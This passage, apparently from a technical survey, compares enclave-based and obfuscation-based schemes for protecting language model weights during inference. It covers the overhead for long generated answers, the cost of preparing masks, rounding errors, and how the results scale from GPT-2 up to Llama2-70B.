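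Most tests also leave out long answers from language models. They process one input and produce one prediction, but a chatbot runs the model again for every token it writes. Each run involves little arithmetic but the same number of trips to the enclave. A model with 32 layers and four trips per layer would make 128 trips per token. If each trip took 0.1 milliseconds, the trips would add more than six seconds to a 500-token answer.

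Amulet would avoid most of those trips but might need new masks for every token. Preparing one set took 0.7 seconds for GPT-2 small, so 500 tokens would take about six minutes at that rate, although each set should take less time for shorter inputs. Rounding errors also matter more in long answers, because a small error that changes one word can change everything after it. Tests that compare only predicted categories wouldn't detect this.

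The largest model in the detailed comparisons of obfuscation schemes is GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, although Saini and colleagues timed their simulation of TransLinkGuard on a model with 8 billion. Larger models may favour obfuscation in some respects. ArrowCloak's advantage over full enclosure grew from 2.4 times for ViT-Base to 3.6 times for GPT2-XL, because the GPU's work grows faster with the width of a matrix than the enclave's does. Li and colleagues report that TEESlice leaves only 0.089% of the computation for vision transformers in the enclave. But a small share of the computation can take a large share of the time, as the breakdown for ArrowCloak shows.

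Tests of whole-model protection cover much larger models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tests Llama2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on protected CPUs and GPUs, using different batch sizes, input lengths and number formats. It finds that protected CPUs with AMX, Intel's built-in circuits for multiplying matrices, can be more cost-efficient than protected H100 GPUs. These are server products, so the result is useful to a company that installs its model on a customer's server but is weak evidence about phones and laptops.
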